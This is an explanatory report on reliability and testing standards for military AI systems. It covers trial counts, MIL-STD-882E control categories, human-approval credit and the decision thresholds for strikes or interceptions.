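Fielding a system at once is the best choice if commanders monitor results closely and act on them, and the worst if they don't. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not confirm that monitoring takes place after deployment. Monitoring is also harder in the field than in a test with known answers, because operators seldom learn which vehicles they missed.

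The example also makes early fielding look better than it is by assuming that a vehicle found later makes up for one missed now. That may be reasonable for a search aid in a quiet sector. But a harmful air-defence system could shoot down a friendly aircraft in three months of use, and no later improvement would make up for that. A force could reasonably field a planning tool in weeks and take a year over a weapon, but a single deadline for all AI models doesn't allow for that difference.

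### What the United Nations and Congress could change

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

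The decision only opens negotiations. Until the experts produce a text, there is no international threshold for how reliable such weapons must be, no test method and no agreed definition of failure. A numerical limit seems unlikely even then, because inspectors checking another country's error rate would need its software and a realistic set of targets, and few armed forces would hand over either. Governments might more easily agree on duties that each could carry out itself, such as testing a weapon in the conditions where it will be used and naming the person who approved it.

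Congress could act sooner. In summer 2026, a Senate panel working on the fiscal 2027 defence bill approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such rules become law only if both chambers pass the same text and, normally, the president signs it. A statute would have an advantage over every American rule described here because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Congress could let each programme set its own reliability threshold, but require it to state that threshold before testing begins and require the independent test office to report whether the system met it.

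## How much testing does it take to show that a reliability threshold is met?

To be 95% confident that a system succeeds in at least 99% of uses, testers need to see 299 successes in a row. For 99.9%, they need 2,995. Safety engineers limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion, and showing that a system meets that limit would take more trials than anyone could run. These figures assume that trials are independent and realistic, which military trials seldom are.

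### The number of flawless trials

Let R be the reliability that testers want to show, expressed as the chance of success in one trial. If trials are independent, a system with exactly that reliability succeeds n times in a row with probability R^n, and a worse system does so less often. At confidence level C, a system that falls short may pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. The shortest test that achieves this satisfies

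R^n = 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up to a whole number. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. At this confidence level, dividing 3 by the permitted failure rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
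|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one failure lengthens the test because it gives a poor system another way to pass. The chance of passing becomes

R^n + n × R^(n−1) × (1 − R),

where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure. With 299 trials, a system that is right 99% of the time would pass about 20% of the time. The figure drops to 5% only at 473 trials.

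The longer test is less likely to fail a good system. A system that is right 99.9% of the time, with a tenth of the error rate the threshold allows, would still fail the 299-trial test about 26% of the time by chance. It would fail the 473-trial test, which allows one failure, about 8% of the time.

A standard has to specify the confidence level as well as the reliability. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, notes that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. Using that level would cut the test for 99% reliability from 299 trials to 69 without making the system more reliable.

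Combat rarely provides enough cases to show that a reliability threshold is met. Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Even if all 11 had been correct, the record would have shown only that reliability was at least 76%, at 95% confidence.

### Why military trials count for less

The formula treats every trial as a fresh sample of the conditions in which the system will work. Repeated flights over one range do not provide that. If the drone aid finds one truck on a given morning, it will probably find the next, because the light and terrain are the same. Statisticians adjust for this with

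effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of trials per flight and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose testers film 300 vehicles on 10 flights, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 trials are then worth about 44, so finding every vehicle would show about 93% reliability instead of 99%. Spreading the same 300 vehicles over 100 flights would make them worth about 214.

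A cooperative mock enemy creates a similar problem. Soldiers who play the enemy follow a timetable and safety rules, and use whatever equipment the range owns. If they have three kinds of decoy, 299 trials amount to about 100 repeats of each and provide no evidence about a fourth. A real enemy would also keep using whichever decoy worked, so the failure rate in combat could be far above the test average.

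Simulated test cases are easy to generate, but thousands of them can contain the same mistake about how dust or radar behaves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists realism among the data problems and warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

Untested scenarios matter more for software than for most machines. An engineer who sees a bridge hold ten tonnes can assume it will hold nine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that engineers cannot rely on such continuity in software, where an obscure combination of events can cause a failure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes models as sensitive to small changes in input and concludes that traditional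 comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

### Why testing cannot show the rarest failures

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too few to estimate the rate well.

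Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a month needs about 16 days of testing to reach the same level. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests would run no faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

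t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

Neither paper rules out measuring more modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014) wrote *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he adds, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. His argument is persuasive for a search aid that is allowed to miss one vehicle in ten, because a few dozen good trials can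 expose a supplier's false claim.

For rarer failures, engineers can test independent safeguards separately. Showing that the Army's two fuze safety features fail together no more than once in 6.25 million uses would take about 19 million flawless trials of the complete fuze. Testing each feature separately to its own limit of one failure in 2,500 takes about 7,500 flawless trials per feature.

The saving depends on the two features failing independently, which is often plausible for a spring and a switch but much less plausible for two programs. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two image classifiers could both miss a truck in dust, for example. Butler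 and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high levels of reliability where engineers most need it.

### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

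Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much more driving. If their true death rate was 20% lower, testers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, or 215 billion if it was only 5% lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven about as far as the lowest of these figures. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts the US death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles,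 which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles without a death.

Mileage alone does not meet that requirement, because a single death would lengthen the test and Waymo's published crash rates combine deaths with serious injuries. The evidence on the combined measure is strong. Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Detecting a difference that large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

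This record does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo gathered most of it after opening the service to passengers. The company uses a safety case to decide whether each software release is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record.

The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities where it operates have little snow. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars had driven hundreds of millions of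 miles, but mostly on city streets, so the record had not shown how they would handle a closed freeway lane.

Few military systems will build a comparable record. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found that even among carmakers, very few had driven enough miles for statistical testing.

### How to reduce the number of trials

Armed forces can get by with fewer live trials, but each way of doing so adds an assumption that someone has to check.

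Reliability growth models predict the next failure from the lengthening gaps between past failures as engineers fix each fault they find. They assume that fixes work and that future faults will follow the same trend. Further testing and fixing also bring smaller improvements, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total test time rose nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The method suits machine learning poorly, since retraining a classifier to recognise trucks in dust can change how it classifies everything else.

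Bayesian methods combine new trials with earlier evidence, called a prior. In a simple version, testers count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If a closely related model passed 200 trials and each counts as half a trial, the new model needs 199 flawless trials instead of 299. The one-half weight is an assumption, and an eager programme office could argue for a higher one. A developer's good track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all eight of a contractor's earlier systems met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will do so is only 90%.

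At extreme reliability levels, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, meaning what the assessor believed before testing. Someone who will run only 1,000 hours of tests but wants even odds that the system will run a million hours without failure must start with nearly that much confidence.

Simulation can replace many live trials if it reproduces the failures that matter. Testers can check this by running the same cases live and in simulation, including cases where the system fails. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that programmes do not each build their own. That would save money and make results easier to compare, but an error in a shared tool would affect every programme that used it.

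Simulation is especially useful for rejecting bad systems. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track, and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. If the simulator overstated the crash rate tenfold, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver and be far too dangerous, but the same error could decide whether a system near the threshold passes.

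Sequential tests let testers stop early under rules fixed in advance. In the 299-trial test, they can stop at the first failure, so testing a system that is right 90% of the time would take only about ten trials on average. These tests assume that early trials are as hard as later ones, so testers should mix the conditions from the beginning. They also can't change the rules during the test. If they see one failure in 299 trials and then decide to continue to 473, a system that is right 99% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing overall, not 5%.

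Data from use can be the largest source of evidence. A force could run an air-defence classifier in the background, disconnected from the launchers, and record how it labels known friendly aircraft. About 3,000 varied flights without a "missile" label would show with 95% confidence that it labels no more than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as missiles. This assumes that peacetime flights resemble wartime ones. The data would not include a damaged jet returning low with a failed transponder, which is the kind of aircraft it is most important to recognise.

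### When the model changes

All of these calculations assume that the system in service is the same as the tested system. A model update creates a system with a different, unknown reliability, even if the developer meant to fix only one fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and they see a long run without a failure caused by the fix as the only way to regain confidence.

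A team that manages 50 live trials a day would need 60 days to show 99.9% reliability, but the Pentagon aims to use new commercial models within 30 days of release. By the time the team finished, the developer might have released another version.

Testers can reuse some of the earlier work. If a system only interprets recorded data, as the drone aid does, they can replay every old case through the new version in hours. They should add new cases each time so that developers cannot tune the model to the old ones. A drone that chooses its own route is harder to retest, because old video does not show what it would have seen from a different path. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls for testing retrained models in both the old and the newly observed conditions. It also notes that forward units may lack the bandwidth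 to send data home, so they will need people who can retrain and retest models in the field.

Armed forces could require retesting by approving each version of a system for only one operating envelope. A new version would then need its own approval, with tests in proportion to the change. A new colour for the boxes might need only a brief check, while a retrained model would need the full replay plus new cases, and a new sensor would need live trials. An independent tester should decide how much testing each change needs, because the developer has an incentive to call changes minor.

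Approval could also depend on monitoring. Suppose the limit for wrong boxes is 1%, and each week an analyst checks 100 of the aid's boxes against another source. The aid is suspended if four or more are wrong. An aid with an error rate at the limit would be wrongly suspended about once a year. An aid whose error rate had risen to 5% would usually be caught within two weeks, but one at 2% would take about seven weeks on average. A force that needs to notice smaller changes sooner would need more checks. The analyst would also need to search some of the raw video, because checking boxes cannot reveal vehicles that the aid missed.

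Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach, planned adaptive regulation, for driverless cars. Regulators would start with pilot studies, review the results on a set schedule, and revise the safety requirements as they learn. For a military system, the first approval might cover a few units for six months and lapse unless the monitoring results justify renewing it. A commander who wanted to keep the system would then have a reason to fund the monitoring.

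## How should the standard change with the authority given to the machine?

A machine that can act without a person's approval needs stronger evidence behind it than one that only gives advice, because nobody may be able to stop its errors before they cause harm. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, applies this principle by requiring less analysis of software when people and other safeguards can intervene. That is justified only if they catch enough of the machine's errors, and the standard does not measure how many they catch.

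### Five categories of software control

*System Safety* (2012), a Department of Defense standard, classifies software by how much control it has instead of how likely it is to fail, because software has no simple failure rate. Engineers put each software function in one of five control categories, then combine the category with the severity of the accident the function could contribute to. This gives a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

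| Control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical | Index if marginal | Index if negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays a hazard that an operator must deal with at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
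| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

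Each index has its own level of rigour. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers then use the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard.

The index sets no limit on errors, so a classifier with a 5% error rate and one with a 0.1% error rate would get the same index if they did the same job.

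Programmes can also skip tasks, but a team that leaves out any index 1 task must record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of the risk. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) also permits changes to the tasks if the buyer and the developer both approve. Both usually want the system in service, so their approval is weak protection.

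### The drone aid as an adviser and as a weapon cue

Suppose first that the drone aid only advises. An operator checks the boxes it draws and reports vehicles to a commander, who uses the reports to estimate traffic on a supply road. A mistake might waste a patrol's afternoon. The aid is in category 4 and the outcome of a mistake is negligible or marginal, so the aid gets index 4 and needs only safety-specific testing.

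If the commander also uses the reports to plan airstrikes, a false box could lead to someone's death, a catastrophic outcome. The table gives index 3 for category 4, but the aid probably no longer belongs in that category, which covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible outcomes. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) treats category 3 as the safest available when software supplies information that could contribute to a catastrophe.

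To qualify for category 3 and get index 2, the aid would need several independent safeguards, such as a second sensor and an automatic comparison with the known positions of friendly vehicles. Without these safeguards, no category fits exactly, and a cautious engineer would choose category 2 and index 1. The same aid could therefore need almost no analysis or the most demanding kind, depending on how others use its reports.

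Suppose the aid can cue a weapon, so that the weapon turns towards a vehicle when the aid draws a box around it. If an operator has to approve each shot and the independent safeguards are in place, the aid stays in category 3 with index 2. The adviser whose reports lead to airstrikes has the same index, which is reasonable because the harm is similar and a person decides in both cases.

If the weapon instead fires unless someone stops it within ten seconds, the aid moves to category 2 and index 1. If it fires at once, the aid moves to category 1 but the index is still 1, so removing the last chance to stop the weapon adds no tasks. Developers of the faster weapon should at least have to show a lower error rate, since no one could stop an error from reaching the target.

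### Adapting the scheme to machine learning

Index 1 requires code analysis, which is a problem for neural networks because reviewers cannot analyse their weights like code. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapons for the US Navy, conclude that developers probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a machine-learning function. Until better methods exist, they recommend giving the software less authority, so that it falls into category 3 and no longer needs code analysis. They accept that this is hard, because an AI function is often the only part of a system that examines the data.

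Their recommendations would require the developer first to explain why conventional code could not do the job, and then to document whether a person or conventional technology could check the AI's output. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes writing this into contracts, with a report that explains why the function needs its level of autonomy "and not a lower level".

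Reducing the machine's authority is good advice if the added check works. But a programme that cannot analyse its model also has a reason to add an approval button that changes little in practice. Moving to index 2 removes the requirement that the programme cannot meet, but the model is no better understood. Index 2 also still requires an analysis of the design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what that would mean for a neural network that its own developer barely understands.

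Other proposals replace the tasks instead of avoiding them. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes 14 tasks that Nagy developed for AI, from requirements to testing. Developers choose among them according to how much confidence they need in the function.

The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started to adapt its software safety rules, including the criteria for control and severity. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, recommends supplementing them with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that can find hazards even where no component has failed. Analysts consider four ways each command in a system could be unsafe. For example, the drone aid might fail to cue the weapon at an attacking vehicle, cue it at a bus,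 cue it at the right truck a minute too late, or keep it pointed at a truck that has since driven into a market. An accuracy test on still images could reveal only the first two problems. Mutuel describes such methods as a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

The standard itself has changed little. An Air Force draft of the next version, MIL-STD-882F, dates from January 2021 and includes an "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index", which Green describes as still under development. A Pentagon working group also considered replacing the standard with a civilian one. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

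In September 2023 the department issued Change 1, a limited amendment that added requirements on harm to civilians. None of the changes that Hales lists affects the control categories. A year later, DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) still presented revising, cancelling and replacing the standard as open options. In June 2026 a standards catalogue listed Change 1 (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023) as the current version. Engineers who classify AI weapons therefore still use control categories from 2012.

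Civil aviation has a simpler scale. The European regulator, EASA, groups AI into three levels of authority, and Mutuel applies what appears to be the same scale to Army aviation. At level 1, the AI augments what a person can do (1A) or helps them decide (1B). At level 2, it works with a person as a team, through cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B). At level 3, it makes decisions and acts on them, and a person can override it at 3A but not at 3B. Mutuel expects the Army to seek approval for systems up to 3A.

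This scale separates machines that a person can override from those that nobody can, a difference that the American index ignores when an error could kill. But the scale describes only who decides and acts. A screen that warns of an incoming missile would be level 1, because the crew decides what to do. MIL-STD-882E puts a warning that demands immediate action in category 2, alongside software that controls hardware directly. For crews with only seconds to respond, like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003, the American category is a better guide to the danger. A good standard would record both who can override the machine and how long they have to do it.

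### Does a human check lower the standard the machine must meet?

It seems natural to accept a less accurate machine if a person approves each of its actions. The person does help by catching errors, but the size of the benefit depends on how many they catch. If e is the machine's error rate and m is the share of its errors that the person misses, then

rate of harmful errors = e × m.

Suppose a machine is wrong about 2% of the vehicles it examines, and the operator catches 80% of those errors. The rate of harmful errors is 2% × 20% = 0.4%. A better machine is wrong about only 1% of vehicles, but the operator sees fewer errors, becomes less watchful and catches only 40% of them. The rate is now 1% × 60% = 0.6%, so the more accurate machine leads to 50% more harmful errors.

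These figures are invented. Experiments on complacency make some loss of vigilance plausible, but they do not show how large it would be. Halving the machine's error rate still reduces harm if the share of errors the operator misses less than doubles. In this example, the operator must catch more than 60% of errors.

The formula also gives the threshold for the machine. If a force will accept a harmful error rate of 0.4%, the machine may be wrong at most

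e = 0.4% / m

of the time. With nobody checking, the limit is 0.4%. With an operator who catches 40% of errors it is about 0.7%, and with one who catches 80% it is 2%. A human check can therefore justify a threshold five times looser, or one that is hardly looser at all. MIL-STD-882E gives the same reduction in rigour in both cases, provided the other safeguards exist.

Testers have to measure m on the machine's own errors, because machines and people often struggle with the same images, such as a truck half hidden by dust. If the machine's error rate is 2% and the operator misses half of those errors, the combined rate is 1%. If the operator misidentifies 5% of all vehicles, using that figure for m would give a combined rate of 2% × 5% = 0.1%, a tenth of the actual rate.

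The number of errors in the trial matters too. If operators catch 40 of 50 errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence, even if the 50 results are independent. A cautious assessor would use 68%, which would tighten the machine's limit from 2% to about 1.3%.

Operators also make mistakes of their own by rejecting correct outputs. If r is the share of correct outputs that they reject, the total error rate is

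e × m + (1 − e) × r.

If the machine errs 2% of the time and the operator catches 80% of its errors, their combined error rate exceeds 2% once the operator rejects more than about 1.6% of the machine's correct outputs. This is one way a person and an AI can do worse together than the AI alone. The extra errors may still be worth accepting, because refusing to fire at an enemy truck is usually less serious than firing at a bus, although refusing to fire at a real missile may not be. A standard should therefore set separate limits for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

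### When human approval deserves credit

Until a trial has measured how many errors operators catch, it is safest to assume they catch none. MIL-STD-882E also limits reliance on people. Its Category 3 requires independent safeguards in addition to the person who completes the command. The standard ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce a risk, below warning devices and physical safety features, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill.

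A human check can work only if the operator has enough time, independent information, the competence to use it and the power to refuse. American safety guidance supports each condition. Category 3 assumes redundant sources of information and a response within the time available. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls for trained operators who have adequate mission information and can take control or abort a mission where feasible.

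Testers can find out whether operators have enough time by measuring how long trained operators take to check a target under a realistic workload. They should look at the slowest checks as well as the average. If the weapon fires after 15 seconds and one check in ten takes longer than that, at least a tenth of the checks will be unfinished when it fires. The number of machines per operator matters as much. An operator who supervises ten drones, each producing one cue a minute, and who needs ten seconds per cue, can check only six of the ten cues that arrive each minute. If the operator catches 80% of the errors in those six, they catch only 48% of errors overall.

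The machine's output can use up the operator's time. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If the order keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the recommendations or follow them without understanding them. The example illustrates a method for finding such problems early in design and doesn't show how often they occur.

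Testers can check whether operators have independent information by hiding the machine's answer, showing them everything else on the screen, and asking them to identify the object. If operators do no better than guessing, their approval adds nothing, however carefully they look. The drone aid's operator might pass in clear weather but fail in dust, because the only other evidence is the same poor video the machine used. A radar track or a report from a ground patrol would help, as long as it did not come from the same software.

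The trials with planted errors that test calibrated trust can also test competence. Some should take place months after training, when operators have had time to forget it. The results apply only to operators with similar training. If a force later halves the training course, it should repeat the trials or withdraw the credit.

An operator's power to refuse depends partly on the weapon's design, because it ends at launch if the weapon has no way to abort afterward. Testers can press the abort control at every stage of an attack and record whether the weapon stops, and how quickly. The Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, which led to Change 1, lists a planned way to abort after launch as a feature that safety reviews should consider.

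Rank and habit can also make refusal difficult. In an exercise, a senior officer could press operators to approve a target the testers know is wrong. If most operators approve it, the force should not count them as a safeguard, even if they can tell the target is wrong. Commanders could review what happened to operators who refused in earlier exercises, because operators who have seen a colleague reprimanded for a delay will probably approve the next target faster.

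Software can take over part of the check. The unmanned systems guide describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a conventional program reviews the AI's planned action before it happens. For example, a program could block any shot within 500 metres of a friendly position. Engineers can verify such a rule fully, and it works as well in the tenth hour as in the first. But rules catch only the errors someone anticipated, so this one would still allow a shot at a bus on an open road.

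The guide also allows software to give consent for firing a weapon, using criteria the operator set or verified in advance. The operator has then approved only a rule, perhaps hours earlier, and has no chance to notice that a particular target is wrong. In that case, a standard should give no credit for human approval of individual shots, but it can credit the software check once testers have measured what it catches.

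Credit should also lapse if operators stop checking after the system enters service. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time and an operator approves 500 of its cues in a row, about ten of those approvals were probably wrong. The force should then apply the stricter error limit for unchecked machines until a new trial shows that operators are catching errors again.

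## How should the standard change with the mission and the operator?

A warship's crew may reasonably fire an interceptor at something that is only 10% likely to be a missile, but a 10% chance that a house contains enemy fighters would not justify bombing it. The mission determines how much harm each kind of error does, and therefore how sure a crew should be before it acts. The operator's skill and habits affect how many of the AI's errors go uncorrected.

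### When to act on an identification

Suppose software gives a probability, p, that an object is hostile. A crew that acts risks a false alarm, and a crew that holds back risks a miss. Acting has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss,

so the crew should act when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing an incoming missile is 20 times worse for a ship than wasting an interceptor, firing is justified when the probability that the target is a missile is above 1/21, or about 5%. If striking the wrong vehicle is 20 times worse than letting an enemy vehicle escape, the cut-off is 20/21, or about 95%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be right to act on a prediction that is probably false, as the ship's crew would if they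 fired at something that was probably not a missile.

Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. The ship uses up an interceptor whether the object is a missile or a bird, so that loss should be counted for correct shots too. If a miss is 20 times worse than losing an interceptor, this only raises the cut-off from 4.8% to 5%. But if interceptors are so scarce that a miss is only twice as bad as losing one, the cut-off rises from 33% to 50%.

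Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied this reasoning to an invented air defence system that combines an electronic friend-or-foe query, visual sighting, automatic target recognition and reports from other units. Under the assumed costs, the probability that an aircraft is hostile must be at least 90% before the system declares it hostile. If one aircraft in ten is hostile and all four sources indicate a hostile aircraft, the probability is about 97%. If only one in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives about 73%, so the lowest-cost rule is never to declare an aircraft hostile.

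Even when one aircraft in ten is hostile, the system declares only 13% of the hostile aircraft hostile. It labels most of the others "unknown-assume enemy", which does not normally lead to an attack. Ralston also tried capping each kind of error at 1%, and the system then gave no identification for a large share of aircraft. A standard that strictly limits both false alarms and misses therefore also has to limit how often the system may give no identification.

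Besides striking or holding fire, crews can often look again. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the cut-offs for medical decisions when a person can review a case for a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a wrongful strike, 1 for a missed target and 0.5 for a second look. The crew should then ignore contacts with less than a 50% chance of being a valid target, look again between 50% and 97.5%, and strike only above 97.5%. The option to look again raises the cut-off for striking, although the calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A ship's crew with ten seconds to respond may not have time for a second look.

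The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If software rates a group of objects as 95% likely to be hostile but only 80% of them are, one strike in five on them is wrongful, instead of one in 20. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that either act automatically or refer a case to a person, with a penalty of 1 for each review and 10 for each wrong action. Using the rule's cut-off, the average penalty per case was about 0.25 for a model with accurate probabilities and 0.99 for a model with poor ones. Having a person review every case would have given an average of 1.

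Developers can instead choose whichever cut-off does best on test data, but this becomes unreliable when one error is far worse than the other. When one wrong action was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews, the cut-off chosen this way depended on a few errors, and for one model it did worse on new data than the rule. For a weapon, testers should therefore check whether the stated probabilities are accurate, with extra cases close to the cut-off.

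### What the rule leaves out

No reference gives a value for the harm of a wrongful strike. Ralston expected such values to rest heavily on "subjective command judgments", and reasonable people disagree about them. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study for Congress, gives two ways to judge the friendly fire of the 1991 Gulf War. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%, but those 35 deaths equal well under 1% of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. According to the study, the first comparison is more appropriate when victory is fairly certain, and the second when the outcome is in doubt.

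The study also warns that very strict precautions against friendly fire can increase total losses, because enemies who escape go on to kill. Some alleged that this happened in 1991, when strict identification rules supposedly spared an Iraqi fighter that later shot down a US jet. The Pentagon thought a ground-launched missile hit the jet, but was not certain.

Testers can report results before everyone agrees on how to weigh misses against false alarms. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, sets out seven cost ratios in advance, which give cut-offs from 10% to 91%. A test report on an air-defence aid could do the same and show commanders how many misses and false alarms to expect at each cut-off.

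Different errors also harm different people. The 5% cut-off for a ship assumes that a false alarm wastes only an interceptor. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, because the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking aircraft. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its answer. In 1987, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark. If a crew must weigh the risk of one outcome against the other, and every death counts equally, the cut-off is 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. A captain responsible for the sailors might well choose a lower one.

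The law of armed conflict limits these choices further. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and take feasible precautions to verify a target. Suppose a commander thinks that letting a bomb-maker escape is 20 times worse than killing a civilian. The rule would then permit strikes on people who are only 5% likely to be the bomb-maker. The law forbids such strikes, however important the commander considers the bomb-maker.

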